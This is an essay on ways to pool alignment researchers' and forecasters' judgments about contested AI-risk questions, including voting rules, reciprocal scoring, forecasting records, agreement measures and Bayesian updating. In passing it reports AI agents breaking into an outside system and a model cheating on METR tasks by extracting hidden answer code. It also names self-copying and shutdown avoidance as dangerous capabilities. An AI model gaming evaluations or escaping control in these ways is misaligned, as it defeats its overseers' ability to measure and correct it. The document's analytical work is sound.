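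In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, John McCoy and Sebastian Seung tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. They propose it for one-off problems such as legal or historical disputes, and the argument over Hugging Face seems to be such a problem.

Later tests on future events found smaller gains. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict football games, US elections and basketball games. The table shows the share of results each method predicted correctly.

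| Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football: all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football: students with high quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections: all online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections: self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections: workers with high quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball: mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule helped a little among forecasters who had shown on a quiz that they knew the subject. It did worst, relative to majority voting, among people who only said they were experts. No existing quiz identifies the people who best understand whether an AI system is out of control, so an organizer would have to rely on reputation or what researchers say about themselves.

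A small group can also manipulate the rule without changing any votes. Suppose 24 of 60 researchers (40%) vote yes, and the average prediction was 42%. Yes is slightly less popular than people expected, so no wins. If six of the yes voters had agreed to predict 0% instead of 42%, the average prediction would fall to 37.8% and yes would win. MIT News describes such sabotage as very hard to carry out, which is probably true of a crowd of strangers, but six alignment researchers could easily coordinate. Using the median prediction instead of the average would make this harder. Paying for accurate predictions would also discourage it, except among people who care more about the verdict than the money.

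### How well alignment researchers know their colleagues

Both the truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule depend on what respondents predict about each other. In 2024 AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research program, tested such predictions by having about 125 alignment researchers rate a series of statements and then predict how the alignment community as a whole would rate them (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

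They were impressively accurate about which lines of research their colleagues considered promising. On several other questions they were wrong:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the community did.
- They predicted that colleagues would see advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research as incompatible. The community leaned fairly strongly the other way.
- They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much colleagues valued high intelligence as the quality that makes someone effective.

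Some of these errors may come from the sample. Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, and compared predictions about the whole field with the respondents' answers. If senior researchers expected AGI sooner but ignored the survey, the predictions could have been right about the field and wrong only about the sample. A critic suspected that the respondents were fairly junior. The team answered that about 80% of them had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year, which shows that they were active in the field but not that they were typical of it.

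If the errors are real, they could make the surprisingly popular rule choose the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of alignment researchers call the Hugging Face attack a loss of control, but researchers had predicted that 75% would. "No" gets 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%, so the rule picks it. That would be the right result if the skeptics knew something that the majority had missed. But the numbers would be the same, and "No" would still win, if the most alarmed researchers posted more often and made the field look more alarmed than it was. The misjudgment about AGI in five years suggests that this second explanation is a real possibility.

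*Whose data can we trust*, a study of survey respondents' predictions about one another, points out that the value of these predictions depends on their accuracy. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) used forecasters' predictions about one another to combine their forecasts on 500 yes-or-no problems, and outperformed the other methods they tried. They could check their method because those problems had known answers. On a contested question, an organizer can check whether researchers predicted the vote correctly, but not whether a surprising vote reveals hidden knowledge.

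### Asking one group to predict another

In reciprocal scoring, the organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two independent groups, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions win larger prizes. Each forecaster should reason that the other group is carefully trying to find the right answer, so the best way to predict its forecast is to find that answer too. An organizer could use this method to forecast whether OpenAI's agents would still break into an outside system in a rerun where scoring information was useless to them.

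Lehmann describes the main experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. The team scored one group against the real outcomes and another on how well it predicted superforecasters' answers. A third group got no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

That is the best experimental result for any of the mechanisms described here, but the experiment was an easier case than a vote among alignment researchers would be. As Lehmann points out, the participants predicted the answers of a separate team known for its accuracy, rather than each other's. They may have assumed that the team's answers would be close to the truth. Alignment researchers have no comparable team whose answers they could predict about the meaning of "loss of control".

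Karger and colleagues also had superforecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The forecasts converged, and the team considers the resulting recommendations sound even in hindsight. But convergence alone proves little, because the method pays forecasters to match each other's estimates.

Karger and colleagues describe how rewarding forecasters for agreeing could go wrong. Three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, do a quick search and answer 100 million, or do nothing and answer zero. Once they settle on any of these numbers, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The lazy answers stop working if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the research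 regardless, and expects that anyone else who did it would reach the same number. But Cotra and Khlaaf have both thought hard about Hugging Face and reached different answers.

A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased should also copy that bias. The proposed remedy is to recruit people with known records of accuracy, but nobody has a record on questions that never resolve. If AE Studio's results are right, each group of alignment researchers would think the other expects AGI sooner than it does. Both groups could then report dates that few of their members believed.

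Private information is a further problem in small fields. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important document should ignore it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the document, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But if their reading overlaps so much that they cover only as much as five independent people would, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

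Karger has continued to develop the idea with Atanasov and Tetlock. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk that nobody can score objectively, but as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. This is more cautious than using it to decide a dispute.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, remove the outside judge altogether. Traders give their probabilities one after another. After each report, the market has some chance of closing, so nobody can be sure of having the last word. The organizer then pays all but a few of the traders according to how close they came to the final probability. If that is *q* and a trader said *p*, the trader's score is

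*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

If the market's final probability is 70%, a trader who said 70% scores −0.61, one who said 60% scores −0.63, and one who said 20% scores −1.19. Higher scores are better, so traders do best if they correctly guess where the market will end.

The design treats the final probability as the truth, assuming that whoever sets it knows more than the earlier traders. That is reasonable if each new trader brings new evidence, but in a small field, later traders may know little that earlier ones didn't. Srinivasan and colleagues support the assumption with a mathematical argument about incentives, which can't show how real traders would behave. If everyone expects alignment researchers to end up at 80%, traders have a reason to say 80% whatever they think of the attack. A group of friends can also agree on a number and keep reporting it until the market closes.

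Where somebody can eventually check the answer, Lehmann recommends the more familiar approach of paying people for accuracy. The check doesn't have to be certain to happen. An organizer could ask the panel for probabilities on ten factual questions about the attack, such as whether OpenAI had applied alignment training to a particular model, and promise to pay for accuracy on any that the company's records later settle. Panelists who don't know which records will become public have a reason to answer all ten honestly, if the payment outweighs whatever else they have at stake. No record will ever settle whether the agents were "rogue", so on that question the organizer can only ask panelists to be honest and make honesty as easy as possible.

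## How accurate specialists are and how much a result should count

Honest answers aren't much use if the specialists giving them are usually wrong. Researchers have mostly tested their accuracy by asking them for predictions, because the right answer eventually becomes known. A vote on the Hugging Face attack calls for a different skill, because voters have to read the reports, work out what the agents were doing, and apply a definition to it. Someone might have foreseen in 2022 that AI agents would soon break into websites and still misread the transcripts of this attack. And a radiologist can read a scan accurately without being able to predict which healthy people will fall ill.

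### How forecasts from 2022 turned out

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups performed about equally well overall. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

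Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
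| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists average 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82 when each row is scored by squared error as a yes-or-no question, where lower is better. Someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If the organizers had asked for votes instead of probabilities, both groups would probably have voted no on all four questions.

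The specialists' forecasts about AI were more accurate than the superforecasters', but that may not be because the specialists understood AI better. Specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and there their optimism made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from specialists and 0.32 million from superforecasters. People who work on a technology may simply expect it to advance quickly, which makes their forecasts more accurate when it does.

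Individual forecasters, including the specialists, also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the participants' median forecast raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a good argument for asking a group, but even the median didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

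None of this helps much in deciding whose views on extinction to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold a distinctive view on the danger from AI. That could change in 2030, when more questions can be scored. One of those depends on a single person's judgment, since it asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

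### Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon

LEAP is too new to have much of a track record, but its spring 2026 forecast for METR's benchmark is already close to being resolved. At the time, AI could complete software tasks of up to 1.5 hours with 80% success. Asked what that length would be by the end of the year, the median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

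METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how an AI agent's 80% time horizon is calculated. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human professional, usually by paying people to do it. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

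The Forecasting Research Institute gives METR's May result for the Claude Mythos preview as 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model at about 4 hours, which would mean all three groups' forecasts were already too low. The question is about the longest horizon reached during the year, so later models can only raise the answer unless METR revises its results.

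Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) extended METR's measurements on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's more recent results, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every four months. At that rate, 3.1 hours in early May becomes about 12 hours by the end of December, more than three times what any of the groups expected. The final figure may differ, but all three groups' median forecasts will very likely turn out too low, as forecasts of AI benchmarks did in 2022.

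The public did much better here than in the tournament. Everyone could see the starting point of 1.5 hours, and most people seem to have roughly doubled it. Specialist knowledge probably added little when there was a clear trend to extend.

Even an accurate forecast of this number would be limited evidence about what AI can do. METR warns that its results aren't a complete record of the most capable models, so the number depends partly on which models its staff have time to test. Its tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Naam estimates from company data that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. If he is right, a forecaster could predict the benchmark perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much work AI can do unaided.

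### The spreadsheet error of 2012

Skeptics of expert opinion on AI once had stronger evidence than they do now. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. This suggested that AI researchers had no special knowledge of the subject.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) noticed that the published dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, with eight possible entries that included "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had reported comparing 62 experts with 33 non-experts, and 62 of the 95 predictions were labelled "expert authority", so they had apparently read the label as meaning that the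 person was an expert. Both accepted that the finding was based on a mistake.

The label covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, as well as non-experts who relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who explained a prediction with a model went into the other group. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others appeared in both groups because the dataset included more than one of their predictions. Since the groups were defined this way and shared some members, it is not surprising that they looked alike.

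Grace didn't have time to sort all the predictions again, but Armstrong produced a rough comparison using four existing categories.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers resemble futurists more than they resemble other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. An organizer choosing between a narrow and a wide panel should expect a similar effect among alignment researchers.

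Neither version of the analysis measured accuracy. Whether two groups make the same predictions doesn't show whether either group is right. The correction removed an argument against asking specialists, but it didn't show that they know more.

### Specialists who classify known cases

Medicine provides better evidence on judging past events than forecasting does. In large clinical trials, a committee of specialists often decides whether each patient had a heart attack or a stroke. The members use the patient's records and a written definition, and they don't know who received the drug. Commonly, two members review each case separately, and if they disagree, a third member or the whole committee decides.

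In a trial of the heart drug eptifibatide with 10,948 patients, a committee reviewed 5,005 suspected heart attacks. Kenneth Mahaffey and colleagues reported in 2001 that the committee and the treating doctors disagreed about 983 of these (20%). Many of the disagreements were about how to count an event that both sides could see in the records. For example, a doctor might treat a heart attack as the one that had brought the patient into the trial, while the committee counted it as a new one. The trial found that the drug modestly reduced deaths and heart attacks using either set of judgments.

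In a trial, mistakes that affect both groups of patients equally tend to cancel out when researchers compare the groups. A vote on Hugging Face would judge a single incident, with no second group for comparison. Alignment researchers would also know whose agents they were judging, and they have no agreed definition of loss of control, whereas the cardiologists had blood tests and heart tracings. Alignment researchers would probably agree less often than the cardiologists in the eptifibatide trial did, although nobody has measured this.

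Better questions can raise agreement between raters. In 2002 Lindsay Wilson and colleagues had two raters separately grade 63 stroke survivors on a standard disability scale, from 0 for no symptoms to 5 for severe disability. The raters gave the same grade to 57% of the patients. They then trained in a structured interview with set questions for each grade, and graded 58 of the same patients again. This time they agreed on 78%. The study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the training. But it suggests that IST's scale, which also runs from 0 to 5, would work better with specific questions for each level than with a short description.

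An organizer could run the same kind of test before a deciding vote. Panelists would separately classify 30 or so past AI incidents, and the organizer would count how often pairs of them agreed. The raw percentage can mislead if one answer is very common. Two people who each say "loss of control" 90% of the time, without looking at the incident, will agree on 82% of cases by luck. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

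κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If those two people agreed on 85% of incidents, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A value that low would mean the verdict depended mostly on who was on the panel. A high value would show the panelists apply the term consistently, though they could all be making the same mistake.

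METR already uses a process similar to the medical committees' to decide whether an agent that succeeded at a task solved the problem or cheated. Software and staff flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them before METR settles the score. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the cheating it detected included extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software, and the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

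Even a result measured in hours and minutes can depend on specialists' judgments about what an AI system did. Figures on how often METR's reviewers agree before they discuss a case would be more relevant to the organizer of a Hugging Face vote than any forecasting record. The reviewers have an easier job than the voters, though, because each task has rules about what is allowed.

### How far a vote should move a belief

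Suppose specialists disagree about a question with a definite but hidden answer, such as whether OpenAI applied alignment training to a particular model. A reader thinks there is a 23% chance that it did. A panel then votes yes. How much should the reader's estimate change?

How much a panel's yes vote should count depends on how often the panel would vote yes if the claim were true and how often it would if the claim were false. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. In the example about LEAP, titotal assumed rates of 90% and 20%, which give a ratio of 4.5. Out of 1,000 disputes like that one, with 230 true claims and 770 false ones, the panel would say yes to 207 of the true claims and 154 of the false ones, so a claim that gets a yes would be true 57% of the time (207/361).

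The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 23% chance is odds of 0.23 to 0.77, or about 0.30. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, and multiplying the two gives odds of 1.34, which is a probability of 57%, as before.

Members of the public know much less about OpenAI's training methods. Suppose that a majority of them would say yes 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a yes moves the reader only from 23% to 31%. (This applies to questions of fact. On how much risk is acceptable, the public isn't estimating a hidden answer.)

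All of these rates are assumptions. Nobody has measured them for a panel of alignment researchers or for the public on questions like this one, and different rates give very different results.

| Who votes | Says yes if true | Says yes if false | Reader's belief after a yes | Reader's belief after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, as first assumed | 90% | 20% | 57% | 4% |
| Panel that is slow to say yes | 60% | 10% | 64% | 12% |
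| Panel that is quick to say yes | 90% | 60% | 31% | 7% |
| Public | 60% | 40% | 31% | 17% |

A panel that says yes to 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones is no more convincing than the public when it votes yes. Its no vote is still informative because it rarely says no to a true claim. The panel that is slow to say yes misses many true claims, but its yes vote is the most persuasive in the table. If a panel says yes 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, its vote should leave the reader's estimate at 23%.

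The organizer could estimate the rates by polling the panel on old disputes that have since been resolved. Given 20 claims that proved true and 20 that proved false, a panel might say yes to 18 of the first group and four of the second. That matches the 90% and 20%, but with so few cases, the real rates could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97% and from 8% to 42%. The least favorable combination would move the reader's confidence in the claim to 33%, and the most favorable to 78%. Finding 40 suitable disputes would also be hard, and the resolved ones may have been easier than those still open.

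### What the size of the majority adds

A panel's yes is stronger evidence when the margin is wider, so an announcement that gives only the result leaves out something the reader needs. Suppose each of 21 panelists has a 60% chance of being right and errs independently. Each yes vote then multiplies the reader's odds that the answer is yes by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no vote divides them by 1.5. If the vote is 11 to 10 for yes, all but one of the votes cancel, and a reader who started at 23% moves to 31%. If it is 15 to 6, nine yes votes remain, which multiply the odds by 1.5⁹, or about 38, and move the same reader to 92%.

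The second figure is far too extreme if the panelists rely on the same sources. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 21 votes are worth only about four independent ones. Shrinking the margin in proportion leaves a lead of just under two votes, which brings the reader's probability to roughly 38%. This adjustment is crude, but it shows that shared sources can matter almost as much as four changed votes.

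A second poll of the same community has the same problem. If their errors were independent, yes verdicts from two panels, each with rates of 90% and 20%, would raise the reader's estimate from 23% to 86%. If the second panel only repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 57%, where the first verdict left it. A panel of security engineers who had never discussed the incident with alignment researchers would be a better choice for the second poll.

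### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Even strong evidence may not lead two sides to agree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment in which people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two specialists, were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other 11 were specialists concerned about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them.

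The participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median skeptic gave a catastrophe a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each camp could summarize the other's arguments well.

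The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute estimated that the answer to one of the top questions would close about 5% of the gap between the camps, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair of participants. If each new answer closed 5% of the remaining gap, halving the disagreement would take about 14 answers, and more if they tended to come out the same way.

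The 5% is an average over the possible answers, and a particular answer could widen the gap. Suppose both camps agree that a certain finding is 4.5 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The finding would move the skeptics from 0.12% to 0.5% and the concerned group from 20% to 53%. Both camps would be more worried, as they should be, but they would be more than 50 points apart instead of about 20. The opposite finding could bring them much closer, mainly by lowering the concerned group's estimate. People who have already considered both possibilities will expect the rises and falls in their own estimate to balance, which is why the average narrowing tends to be small. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

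The superforecasters' better records are a reason to side with them. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone predicting a break with the past has no precedents to cite. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that such an argument is likely to be flawed if it fails to convince people chosen for predicting well, and added that superforecasters have less to lose by changing their minds than people who work on AI safety. The tournament's results weaken the case for the superforecasters a little, because they were the less accurate group on AI progress, and participants' accuracy was not associated with any particular view of the long-term risk.

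The camps were closer than their headline figures suggest. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, a major fall in population and widespread misery. The median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Much of the disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous, but a poll covering only catastrophe by 2100 would have made it look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

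People who disagree about the Hugging Face attack will usually disagree about the panel too. Cotra might accept that a panel of alignment researchers would say "loss of control" 90% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. Khlaaf might expect the panel to say it 90% of the time whatever the agents had done. A "loss of control" verdict would then change Cotra's belief a lot and Khlaaf's not at all, and neither would be reasoning badly.

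Poll results can still matter to people who trust the respondents. In the experiment, one of the most informative questions for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk over time. An organizer who wants to persuade both sides might therefore poll each side's peers, poll the same people again as evidence comes in, and ask both sides beforehand which results would change their minds.
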